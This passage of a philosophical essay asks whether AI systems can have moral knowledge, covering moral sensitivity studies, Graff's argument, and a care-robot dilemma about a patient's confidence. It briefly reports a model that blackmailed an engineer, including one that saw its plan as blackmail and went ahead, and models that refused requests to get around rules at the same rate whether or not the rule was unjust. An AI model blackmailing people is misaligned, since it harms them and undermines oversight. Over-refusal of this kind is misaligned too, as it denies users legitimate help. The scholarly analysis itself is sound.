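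Some philosophers think moral concepts are shapeless from a purely descriptive point of view. Peter Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines this as meaning that the acts a moral concept correctly applies to have no natural feature in common. A blow, a joke and a failure to write back can all be cruel. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare moral concepts to the concept of a tin opener. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so physics gives no reason to group tin openers together. Someone who knows what they are for can group them easily.

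Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that people's moral judgements follow descriptive information closely. We hear that someone broke a promise and think that she did wrong. Then we hear that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we think again that she did wrong. This fits their argument that people couldn't learn to apply moral words to new cases if right acts shared no pattern.

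Suppose that situations differ in only three yes-or-no features: whether the act breaks a promise, whether it saves a life, and whether it causes other deaths. That makes 8 kinds of situation and 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into right and wrong. A child who has learned the verdicts on six kinds has narrowed the 256 down to four. Each remaining kind is right under two of the four and wrong under the other two, so if all four are equally likely, she can only guess. With 20 features there are more than a million kinds of situation, and she will have met hardly any of them. Yet children do much better than chance, so they must be picking up some regularity.

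Defenders of shapelessness can agree that there is a regularity but deny that it is descriptive. They may say, as McDowell does about cruelty, that a child learns to spot it because she grasps the point of the word. But her brain is a physical system, so whatever it responds to must have some physical description, however long. Whether this counts as a pattern depends partly on how "pattern" is defined. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are almost certainly right if any regularity that a finite brain can pick up counts, but their argument from learning doesn't establish a pattern if it has to make sense to someone with no moral concerns.

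They also argue from the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. In a "limited defense" of shapelessness, Tsu tries to show only that their objection fails, not that moral concepts are shapeless.

The looser sense of "pattern" is the one that matters to an engineer, because a network can learn a regularity that nobody could state, as long as the examples contain it.

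### Guarini's networks

Philosophers were interested in this possibility long before today's models. Paul Churchland (1998) proposed that moral knowledge resembles what a neural network acquires in training, when many small adjustments lead it to produce the right outputs for its inputs. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, suggested that such networks could help explain how people classify cases without principles.

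In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Marcello Guarini trained simple recurrent networks to classify cases of killing and allowing to die as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". These networks take in a description one item at a time and combine each new item with a record of what came before. Each case specified who did what to whom, and some included a motive or a consequence, such as self-defence, financial gain or the saving of many innocent people. In training, the network received the correct answer for each case but no rule connecting the cases. It could then also classify combinations that were not in its training data.

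So a machine can sort at least simple moral cases without looking up a principle, as Dancy had suggested. But Guarini thought the results raised problems for Dancy. A trained network in effect arranges cases in a space, with cases it treats alike close together. Guarini examined such a space and found it hard to interpret on the view that a feature's significance depends entirely on its context. It was easier to interpret using contributory standards, such as that killing counts against an act even when something else outweighs it. Such standards are closer to Ross's view of duties than to Dancy's.

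Guarini also pointed out that classification leaves out how people revise their moral judgements. They compare two cases that are alike except in one respect and ask whether that difference justifies a different verdict. He argued that principles best explain this kind of revision. His networks didn't do it, so someone had to change their training cases.

The experiments are weak evidence about shapelessness, because Guarini chose both the vocabulary and the answers. The networks received words such as "kills" and "self-defence", so a person had already found the relevant features and classified the act. If a network learns to combine a few such features, that shows that one person's verdicts on a narrow range of killings follow a pattern, but not whether cruel acts share anything a camera could detect. Delphi's success with everyday cases is better evidence of a learnable pattern, but Delphi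 also started from descriptions people had written.

### Moral judgement from images

Photographs come closer to testing perception than written descriptions do, because nobody has already picked out the relevant features in words. The Socio-Moral Image Database, which Damien Crone and colleagues published in 2018, contains 2,941 photographs and more than 820,000 ratings from 2,716 people of qualities such as how morally wrong or right the content is. Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with these ratings.

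In 2022 Yujin Jeong and colleagues trained a classifier on written examples from the ETHICS questions and then used it to judge pictures. Their method relied on CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences in the same numerical form, so that the representation of a photograph of a theft is close to that of the words "someone stealing". The classifier was not trained on any pictures with moral labels, but it could pick out many of the images that people consider immoral. The result is what we would expect if Väyrynen is right that a single ability to judge can work on information from any source, and it does not support the idea of a specifically visual moral sense.

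Vision-language models, which accept pictures and text together, can also explain their verdicts. Bei Yan and colleagues tested ten of them in *M³oralBench* (2024), using computer-generated pictures of everyday moral situations, and found notable weaknesses. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the errors Kelly and colleagues found show that they still have trouble interpreting pictures. A model that mistakes a rescue for an assault will condemn it even if the model's values are good.

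As with Delphi, even a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with the people who supplied the labels. Suppose that they judge 1,000 photographs as wrong or not wrong and are mistaken about 100 of them. A model that always gave the morally correct answer would agree with them 900 times and score 90%. A model that had learned to predict their labels, mistakes included, might score 95%. If its 5% of misses fell equally often on good labels and bad ones, it would be morally correct in

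0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of cases. The test would rank it above the model that was never wrong.

Researchers could separate the two abilities better with pairs of pictures that look alike but differ in one morally important respect. For example, a man might shove a woman out of the path of a car in one picture and into its path in the other. A model that had only learned to associate shoving with disapproval would condemn both. Even more revealing would be pictures in which most people overlook a wrong at first but agree that it is wrong once someone points it out. A model that spotted the wrong straight away could hardly be predicting people's first reactions, though it might be predicting their considered ones.

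Photographs also leave out some social facts. A picture of a man slashing a tyre doesn't show whose car it is, so even the most skilled viewer couldn't tell from the picture alone.

Whether a machine that passed all these tests would perceive moral properties depends on the theory. Audi requires an experience with a felt moral element, so a machine without consciousness could at most detect wrongness, not perceive it. Harman's challenge also applies to the machine, since pixels and training data would fully explain its verdict without any mention of moral facts, but he thought something similar was true of people. On Väyrynen's account, the onlooker at the cat burning makes a trained judgement from what she sees and what she already believes. A machine could do the same functionally without sharing her horror.

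## Do today's AI systems notice what matters morally?

Suppose an examiner writes out the care robot's dilemma about the daughter's phone call and gives it to a language model. Most models would discuss confidentiality, honesty and the risk to the man's health, but the examiner has already picked out the morally important details. The robot has a harder job, because it has to notice for itself that one muttered request mattered more than the rest of the evening, which included a delivery, a television programme, half a bowl of soup and forty remarks about the neighbours.

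Moral sensitivity is the skill of noticing which features of a situation are morally relevant, and how. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) describe how people who write test cases do most of this noticing themselves. The writers keep the details that clearly matter and leave out eye-catching but irrelevant ones, such as the weather or a brand name. They use words like "steal" and "lie", which make the moral issue obvious, and they arrange the events as a dilemma that ends in a question. Because people normally mention only what is relevant, a reader can also assume that every detail left in is relevant.

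*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the ethics of language models. By its count, only one made a model find the relevant details in a raw stream of information, using an interactive test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information, and five used anything other than text. The paper compares the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but the criticism is fair. A robot that would read "evening dose declined" from its log to the daughter without noticing a moral problem could still get full marks on such a test, because the question would point the problem out.

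### Graff's argument

UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the philosopher Joshua May's university, explains his distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, a robot with a broken loudspeaker would keep every secret, but nobody would credit it with understanding confidentiality.

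In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Ethics and Information Technology), Graff (2024) argues that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence because they can't have full moral sensitivity. He asks whether a machine could reliably choose an acceptable option across a wide range of situations, including new ones, and doesn't require it to have consciousness or free will. A good record isn't enough, because the machine may just have been lucky. He assumes that people agree about which options are acceptable, so his argument doesn't depend on moral disagreement.

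Graff takes his account of sensitivity from four philosophers influenced by Aristotle: McDowell, Martha Nussbaum, David Wiggins and Stuart Hampshire. They hold that nobody can codify sensitivity, and Graff relies on Nussbaum's point that a rule can mention only features that could occur again. But a friendship depends partly on the history two particular people share, which can affect what they owe each other. The four also regard sensitivity as a practical skill, like playing jazz or translating a text, that people acquire through guided practice. Finally, they regard it as semi-perceptual. A good carer often recognises straight away, without reasoning, that a request matters, much as she recognises a friend's face.

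This causes trouble for machines that follow rules of the form

F₁, ..., Fₙ → A

where each F is a type of morally relevant feature and A is an action. Graff's own example is a healthcare robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Its rule might be to alert the family if missing the medicine raises the risk of a fatal illness. Whether it should do so depends on whether the man is thinking clearly, and on whether his family is overbearing, which families can be in countless ways. The programmer could add the condition that the family is "appropriately concerned", but then the robot would need rules for recognising appropriate concern from tone of voice, frequency of visits and much else.

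People miss things too. Graff replies that we can correct a person by drawing her attention to what she overlooked, which may also improve her judgement in other cases. We can only give a rule-driven machine another rule, which fixes one specific failing.

This objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because they can pick out features that nobody has listed. Graff's argument against them is that examples alone don't settle how to go on to new cases, as Wittgenstein illustrated with a pupil who learned to add 2. People mostly go on in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. They have similar bodies and natural reactions, such as looking where a finger points. They also have a similar upbringing, in which adults explain what was wrong with an act through familiar comparisons, a certain tone of voice or the question "How would you feel?" A network has had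 neither that kind of body nor that upbringing, and it may be trained with labels that only mark an act as wrong.

Suppose a patient must avoid gluten but sometimes forgets, and a robot learns from examples to intervene when he orders bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it learned what the forbidden food looks like but not why it is forbidden. Graff sees the same danger in image classifiers that correctly identify a panda but label it a gibbon after the image is altered in a way that makes no real difference to a human eye.

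He accepts that larger training sets greatly improved image recognition and language processing, but he expects them to help less with morality. A moral situation includes sights, sounds and shared memories that are hard to put into a training example, and society keeps producing situations that no past example covers. He concludes that a trained machine might do the right thing as often as a good person does, but that nobody could reliably predict that it would.

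Graff still sees a role for rule-based machines where designers can list nearly all the relevant features and say, without exceptions, how each one counts. He suggests looking for public decisions in which officials should not use discretion. Disaster triage may qualify, since many people want it to be impersonal and most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it.פraud detection in benefit systems does not qualify. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, mostly over innocent administrative mistakes, and several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms.

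### Burying the relevant features in noise

If Graff is right, trained systems will make kinds of mistakes that people don't. *Discerning What Matters* offers some early evidence. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a verdict, and say what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public answered 12 cases from published research. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. For the second experiment, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues made 12 new cases from unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also answered these cases, and 586 people judged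 the answers.

The analysis gives each respondent a strength, β, such that the probability of a judge preferring i's answer to j's is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

On a scale where the public's strength is set at zero, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features in the published cases. This means a judge would prefer its answer to the public's about 58% of the time. The table gives the other clear differences on this task as percentages, calculated in the same way.

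| Model | Published cases | New, noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighing features in the noisy cases. No model differed clearly from the public in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a verdict. We would expect this if the usual tests make models look better than they are by presenting the morally relevant features already picked out.

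The differences are modest, though, and noise may not explain all of them. The two experiments used different cases and different human respondents, and the judges were mainly North American in the first and British in the second. A better test would have used the same cases with and without the noise. The judges also showed no clear preference for the philosophers' answers over the public's. Philosophers may notice no more than other people, or the judges may have been unable to tell. Lazar, who worked on the study, says in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway such judges.

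### Testing whether the answer stays the same

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, compared each model with itself instead of using human judges. Adding a morally irrelevant detail should not change which features the model picks out.

Their test, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in four social settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The researchers then added distractions. Some versions followed a short, unrelated story with a positive, negative or neutral mood, some followed an unrelated chatbot conversation, and some contained irrelevant details. The stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which found that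 such distractions shifted models' moral judgements by 30% or more in some cases.

Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each version. To compare two lists, a separate program turned each feature into a long row of numbers, or vector, so that phrases with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. The similarity of list A to list B is then

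S(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ max cos(a, b)

where the sum runs over every feature a in A, |A| is the number of these features, and the maximum picks out the closest feature b in B.

A model's lists for two unrelated cases averaged 0.61 in similarity. Its lists for the clean and distracted versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, and every model scored well above its own figure for unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what most of them were about. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored near or below the figure for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

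Lazar, who also worked on this study, writes that moral sensitivity to written cases "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may not be demanding enough. One weakness is that an average can hide the very omission that matters. Imagine that a model lists ten features of the care robot's evening. After a distraction it lists nine of them again, each with a similarity of 0.85, but leaves out the man's request for secrecy, whose closest remaining match scores only 0.60. The average is

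(9 × 0.85 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.825

which is in the range that the eight models achieved.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The first study tested whether a model's list was better than a person's, and the second tested whether it resembled the model's own earlier list, so one model could easily fail the first test and pass the second. The models in the second study were also about a year newer, so some of the improvement is probably real.

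The cases also differed: the first study removed morally loaded language, while MORPH-1K favoured the cases that scored highest on a dictionary of moral words, because these were the clearest examples. Putting an unrelated story before a case full of words like "betrayed" does little to hide its moral features. In both studies the researchers told the models to look for morally relevant features, which indicated that there were some to find.

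A stable answer can also be wrong. A model that never identifies shame as a possible reason for a man looking away will miss it in both versions of a case, and its stability score won't drop. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a model giving generic answers would look perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated cases helps detect such answers, since a model that always listed "honesty, autonomy and harm" would score just as highly on those cases. But the comparison can't reveal a consideration that a model consistently misses. Their evidence that models do well on clean cases comes from earlier studies that used human judgements.

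A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. A distraction might leave the list unchanged but alter how much weight the model gives each item, which would make the shifts that Shaw and colleagues found compatible with the MORPH-1K results. For example, the care robot might notice the man's request every time but still tell his daughter on evenings when it has just read something sad.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested how complete models' lists of moral considerations are. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should consider, and had models write their own. Three leading models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. That is a strong result, but four small models covered 81% to 86%, even though their analyses of the dilemmas scored far lower than those of the leading models.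 Either small models notice nearly everything that matters, or a fairly generic checklist will cover most of what a philosopher writes down.

### Tests of competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, including May, propose better tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026). According to UAB Reporter, they start from the problem that a model can imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Models have in effect memorised the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so researchers need new questions that a model can't answer well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family tree. They also recommend varying the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it asked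 for a brief reply in their own words.

A second problem is that many considerations can bear on one case, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it usually isn't when the lie keeps a surprise party secret. The day of the week on which the lie is told makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest building cases with interchangeable parts, some morally relevant and some not.

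This would add something important to MORPH-1K, which changes only what shouldn't matter. A test for the care robot might include these variations:

| Change to the case | Should it affect the robot's reasoning? |
|---|---|
| The man never asked for secrecy | Yes |
| He refused insulin instead of a vitamin | Yes |
| The daughter rings on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No |
| The flat has green curtains instead of blue ones | No |

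A model with one answer for everything would fail on the first two rows, and a model that reacted to every change would fail on the last two. Lazar describes a study by his group in which some models gave nearly uniform answers. Users asked for help getting around rules, some of them unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar blames the models' training in compliance. If he is right, the models may have noticed that a rule was unjust and refused anyway.

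The roadmap's third problem is moral pluralism. Values vary between cultures and areas of life, and Haas and colleagues accept that no clever test will change this. They suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may need an international effort. In some families, everyone would expect the daughter to know about her father's health, and his request for secrecy would count for less. Somebody therefore has to fill in the right-hand column of the table before the test begins, and in hard cases reasonable people will disagree about what belongs there.

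May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he says future ones might. His disagreement with Lazar is smaller than it looks, because Lazar's claim is about picking out features in written cases, while competence also requires that those features determine the answer.

None of these tests shows whether a model would notice a moral problem without being asked to look for one. Researchers could test this by giving the care robot a recording of the whole evening and a routine task, such as writing a summary for the daughter, without mentioning ethics. A morally sensitive robot would pick out the refused dose. Snoswell and colleagues recommend such unfiltered material, and Lazar suggests using records from working AI agents where people already know something morally important happened.

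### How much of Graff's argument survives

Graff's case against rule-driven machines is largely intact, since the recent successes all come from trained language models. His case against trained systems is now much weaker. He assumes that a network learns morality only from labels, and that nobody can ask it to imagine another person's point of view, but language models also learn from advice, arguments and novels. Someone can tell a robot built on one that the danger is gluten, not bread, ask it why it stopped the man at the bakery, and object to its answer. Having a human body and childhood may not be the only way to learn to go on as other people do.

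The MORPH-1K results also suggest that irrelevant material doesn't easily mislead today's models when they read a moral case. But they don't rule out failures like the panda classifier's, because researchers had searched for alterations that would fool that classifier, whereas the MORPH-1K distractions were not tailored to any model's weaknesses.

Graff's worry about evidence still applies, but in a different form. He says we judge a person's moral competence partly by the reasons she gives and how she gives them, and he thought machines would lack these signs. Language models now produce them in abundance, which makes them less informative. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the risk that people will see a mind in fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds. When a nurse says "I see your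 point", it is good evidence that she understands, but the same words are much weaker evidence when they come from a system that has learned from millions of people saying them.

Tests can make up for some of this. Graff thinks statistical performance can't establish competence, because any finite record of answers is consistent with many ways of answering future cases. That is true, but some records are much better evidence than others. If a model's answers to thousands of new cases changed when the morally relevant facts changed and stayed the same when they didn't, luck would be a poor explanation. Nobody has yet shown that a model can do this in the kind of life the care robot would share with its patient.

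His point about the richness of moral situations holds up best. Nearly all the encouraging results come from short texts, which leave out tone of voice and the history between the people involved. Zhu and Lazar mention EgoNormia, a 2025 test based on first-person video, on which the best models scored far below humans. Lazar objects that many of its multiple-choice questions are ambiguous. His group has labelled 190 video clips for a similar test, but he says the test can't yet support definitive claims about what models can do.

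Graff also asked whether machines would do the right thing, but most of these studies measure only what models write about a case. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A model can show the first without the second, as did the model that recognised its plan as possible blackmail and went ahead with it.

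The advice to begin with restricted public domains is still sensible for rule-based machines, but language models may be useful elsewhere. A language model could read a Dutch parent's explanation of a mistake on a form, which a checklist cannot take into account. The care robot's work is private, personal and requires much discretion, so by Graff's standards it is among the least suitable jobs for a machine. On the present evidence, a care company could reasonably let the robot point out moral problems to a nurse, but not yet rely on it to notice them all.

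## How do the five depend on one another, and is anything missing?

An engineer would have difficulty building the care robot's five kinds of knowledge as separate stages, because the early stages need results from the later ones. In such a design, one program would pick out what matters in the evening, and the next would establish the facts. Others would predict what each possible reply leads to and classify the replies, and the last would consult the norms and choose.

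When the daughter rings, the robot has thousands of stored facts, and it ought to check whether her father asked for secrecy. But it has a reason to check only if it has noticed that something he said might be a confidence. To notice that, it needs facts, such as that he lowered his voice, and some idea of what a confidence is. To classify the reply "He has had a quiet evening" as deceptive or not, it has to predict what she will take the words to mean. It predicts her beliefs, rather than some other effect such as a change in her pulse, because it has a norm against deceiving.

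### How people and trained networks cope with the circle

Let S be the facts that the robot attends to and N the norms that it consults. Each depends on the other:

N = g(S) and S = h(N)

The robot can't finish working out either S or N before it starts on the other, which is partly why the frame problem is so hard for a moral agent. But it can start with a guess and correct it. When the daughter asks her question, the robot recalls the norms of being helpful and honest, so it looks for news of her father. It finds the refused tablet and his request. The request reminds it of the norm about confidences, which has an exception for serious harm, so it checks what the tablet was for. Once another round would change neither S nor N, it can answer.

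The rounds can also settle on the wrong answer. If the first search finds "evening dose declined" but misses the muttered request, helpfulness and honesty both favour reading the entry out, and neither gives the robot a reason to search further. The robot then betrays him, and a consistency check would not catch the error because the robot's facts and norms fit together perfectly.

People have blind spots of this kind too. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, retells Karen Jones's story of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but reliably recognises only blatant cases. When women called certain men sexist on subtler grounds, he sometimes couldn't see those grounds, or couldn't see them as evidence. More thought wouldn't have helped him much, because he would still have had the same blind spot. Jones thinks he should have taken the women's word for it.

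Most people manage because others correct them and they never have to start from nothing. A child who blurts out a secret learns from one incident what a secret is, why it matters and what happens when it gets out. Developers train a language model end to end, adjusting the whole network at once to improve its final output, so no stage has to be trained before another. The people who wrote its training texts had already made their norms, facts and classifications roughly consistent, and the model learns all three together.

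Faults are harder to locate in a single network, however. If a robot with separate stages reads out the log entry, an engineer can inspect what each stage passed to the next. With a single network, she can supply one piece of knowledge and see whether the answer changes. If the robot keeps the secret once she reminds it of the man's request, it had probably overlooked the request. If it still tells the daughter, it may not count the request as a confidence, or may give confidences too little weight. The test is imperfect because a reminder also hints that the request is important.

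### Making one part easier makes another harder

Designers can reduce the need for judgement by writing more detailed rules. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines a programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid making people suffer and therefore programs it not to make them cry. But children cry when a nurse vaccinates them, so the programmer adds an exception, and will soon need another. Véliz says the algorithm would still be following stand-ins for morality.

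The care company could replace "keep confidences" with a rule that applies when a relative asks about medicine, the dose was not critical, the patient was competent, he asked for secrecy and the relative has no legal authority over his care. This rule is easy to apply, except for judging whether the patient was competent. But somebody has to know that the rule is right. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations that each need a verdict, and ten make 1,024. An ethics panel that readily agrees about confidences in general may have no idea what the verdict should be for a particular combination.

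If the robot's only instruction is to maximise everyone's welfare, the difficulty becomes forecasting. Suppose telling the daughter would let her help, adding 3 units of welfare, but her father would stop confiding in the robot if he found out, losing 60. Telling her is then better only if the chance that he finds out is below 3/60, or 5%. Nobody knows whether that chance is 3% or 8%. A rule of thumb to keep confidences would avoid the forecast, but the robot would again have to recognise what counts as a confidence.

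A narrow domain reduces all five demands. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan distinguish between explicit ethical agents that can handle moral problems in a single domain and general-purpose ones. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Adam Poulsen recommends giving care robots "limited moral freedom", so that they make ethical decisions only in situations their designers have specified. A robot that dealt only with medicine reminders would need a few norms, a list of tablets and a forecast of the effects of each missed dose. Graff's proposal to use rule-based machines in restricted public domains has a similar advantage.

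However, the daughter asks how her father is without mentioning medicine, and a robot limited to medicine has to realise that this ordinary question is at the edge of its domain. Limiting a robot to one domain also conflicts with what the main AI companies are trying to build. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good will have to make moral judgements of its own.

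The robot could instead refer hard cases to a human. Formosa and Ryan mention Corti, a system that analyses speech and breathing during emergency calls and advises the operator on whether the caller may be having a heart attack. The operator is already on the line and makes the decision. Formosa and Ryan think machines may need moral judgement when handing the decision over would be impossible or too slow, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. Ben Byford, another contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, adds that people in such a car may not stay alert enough to take over.

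The daughter's call is less urgent. The robot can promise to ask her father to ring back and then consult the nurse, but only if it realises that it needs help. Sparrow (2021) reports in *Why machines cannot be moral* that some critics think it obvious that nobody will be able to program machines to identify ethical dilemmas as they arise. That may be too pessimistic about language models, but the cases a robot fails to recognise are likely to be among those it handles worst, because the same blind spot can cause both failures.

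Peter's example suggests a partial solution. He doesn't have to spot each difficult case if he knows that he is bad at the whole subject and defers on all of it. Likewise, the robot could refer every question from a relative about a patient to a nurse, even if it seems easy. But if one nurse covers 40 patients, and each has three such calls an evening that take her five minutes each, she will have ten hours of calls. The company would have to refer fewer of them, and the robot would need more judgement to choose which ones.

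### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers think a machine with all five kinds of knowledge would still lack something a moral agent needs. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this in 2015 about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) describes their first objection, which applies the uncodifiability thesis to weapons. Their second objection would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than people.

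Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and misidentifies things, so he attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a weapon that can't be guided by moral reasons does so only 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser see some force in this comparison, but they reply that the weapon still wouldn't act for the right reasons, which they think just war theory requires of combatants. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, whom most people would be uneasy about sending to fight even if he obeyed every rule of war. They accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh this objection.

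The weapon here lacks a connection between what it knows and why it acts, rather than knowledge itself. The care robot might know why confidences matter but keep the man's secret only because discreet robots sell better. That motive can affect what it does later, for instance if the daughter turns out to be paying the bill. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that a model which reaches the correct answer for the wrong reasons is highly unreliable in new or ambiguous situations.

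*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) explains what responding to reasons could mean for a machine. Semler's character Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. Semler requires Aleks to notice the bystander, to count the injury as a reason against the short route, and to be disposed to choose differently if the reasons were different. The robot could meet this standard if it treated the man's request as a reason for silence and would have answered differently had he not made it. Purves and his colleagues would want more, because they doubt that machines have the attitudes involved in taking something as a reason.

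One can also question whether a weapon must act for the right reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) points out that real soldiers are only likely, not certain, to do so, and argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is preferable. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that the objection is unsound. The comparison with real soldiers is a good defense of a machine that has no reasons at all. It works less well for language models, since the one that cited American interests before blackmailing an engineer was, at least functionally, acting for a bad reason.

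Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models don't act for reasons in any sense that matters. Keshet writes that their outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons", and that picking words partly at random isn't choice. Keshet is right about the randomness. But if a model reliably keeps the secret when the man has asked it to and answers openly when he hasn't, something besides chance is guiding it. More knowledge wouldn't settle whether the model also owns its answer as a commitment.

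### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but many would hesitate to take her word on whether it is wrong to eat them. Alison Hills explains the difference by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Someone who trusts a reliable friend may well learn that eating meat is wrong, but to understand why, she has to grasp the reasons. Hills describes this grasp as a set of six abilities.

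Someone who understands why a moral claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the claim from the reason, and give the reason when given the claim. She can also do the last two for a similar claim with a similar reason. In the robot's case, the claim is that it shouldn't tell the daughter about the tablet, and the reason is that her father asked it not to and no serious harm will follow. A robot that has merely received the claim as an instruction knows what to do tonight. But if the man slips in the bathroom next week, isn't hurt, and asks it not to tell his son, it will need another instruction, while a robot that understands the reason can work out the answer.

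Hills also thinks understanding is necessary for morally worthy action, which is right action for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives correct change just because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but not because of what makes it right. Julia Markovits disagrees, and thinks acting on moral advice can have moral worth, just as a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's advice seems to be acting for a good reason.

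Whether understanding is knowledge depends on how broadly one uses the word "knowledge". Hills says understanding is more like know-how than like knowing a fact, because people acquire it by practice and usually can't pass it on by telling. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that it is just the ability to know right from wrong. On either view, it counts as knowledge in the functional sense, and much of it is the skill of applying norms to new cases. Hills's account therefore gives more reason to be strict about what having the first five involves than to add a sixth.

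An examiner can also test for the abilities Hills describes. Language models can follow explanations and give them fluently. It is harder to show that they can apply a reason to a new case, but the way Claude's behaviour improved after training on ethical advice is some evidence that they can. Freire and colleagues object that successful answers to moral scenarios don't show that a system has the understanding or concern that normally lies behind moral judgement. Hills's test partly answers the objection about understanding, because it requires connected answers across several cases and not just one correct verdict, but it doesn't test for concern.

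Hills thinks that a fully virtuous person would rarely trust someone else's moral judgement, but that doing so may be best for someone whose own judgement is poor. A robot with patchy understanding that asks the nurse and does what she says is acting sensibly, though it falls short of Hills's ideal.

### Whose decision is it?

Robert Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that moral dilemmas belong to particular people. In his main example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will most likely live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam downloads an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

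Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and with Charles, who takes a garage's advice about a noisy engine. Adam seems shallow in a way that the other two don't, even if his app is as good at ethics as Brian's is at arithmetic. Sparrow says that any competent person could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody can take over Adam's dilemma. If Adam later thinks that he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for what he did, not for the app's reasoning.

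Sparrow adds that the value of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Words that would otherwise be banal may be worth hearing if they come from someone who has faced the same choice as Adam. A machine hasn't lived such a life, and it has no face or body that could show it means what it says, so Sparrow argues that it can't have moral authority. Sparrow also struggles to imagine a machine that could feel remorse.

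Very little of this is about knowledge. An experienced friend does know something that Adam doesn't, but Sparrow thinks the same sentences would carry much less weight if a machine said them, because the machine lacks standing.

The best reply is that Adam is handing over a decision that was his to make, but the care robot has to say something because the daughter is already on the phone. Sparrow would say that the decision then belongs to the people who designed the robot or chose to use it, and that they are responsible for it. A machine ethicist can accept this and still want the robot to choose well. Sparrow himself agrees that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect.

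His argument is more persuasive about advice. If the man asks whether he owes his daughter the truth about his health, the robot can set out the considerations, as a book could. It shouldn't let him treat its answer as final, and a friend who has hidden an illness from his own children would probably be more help.

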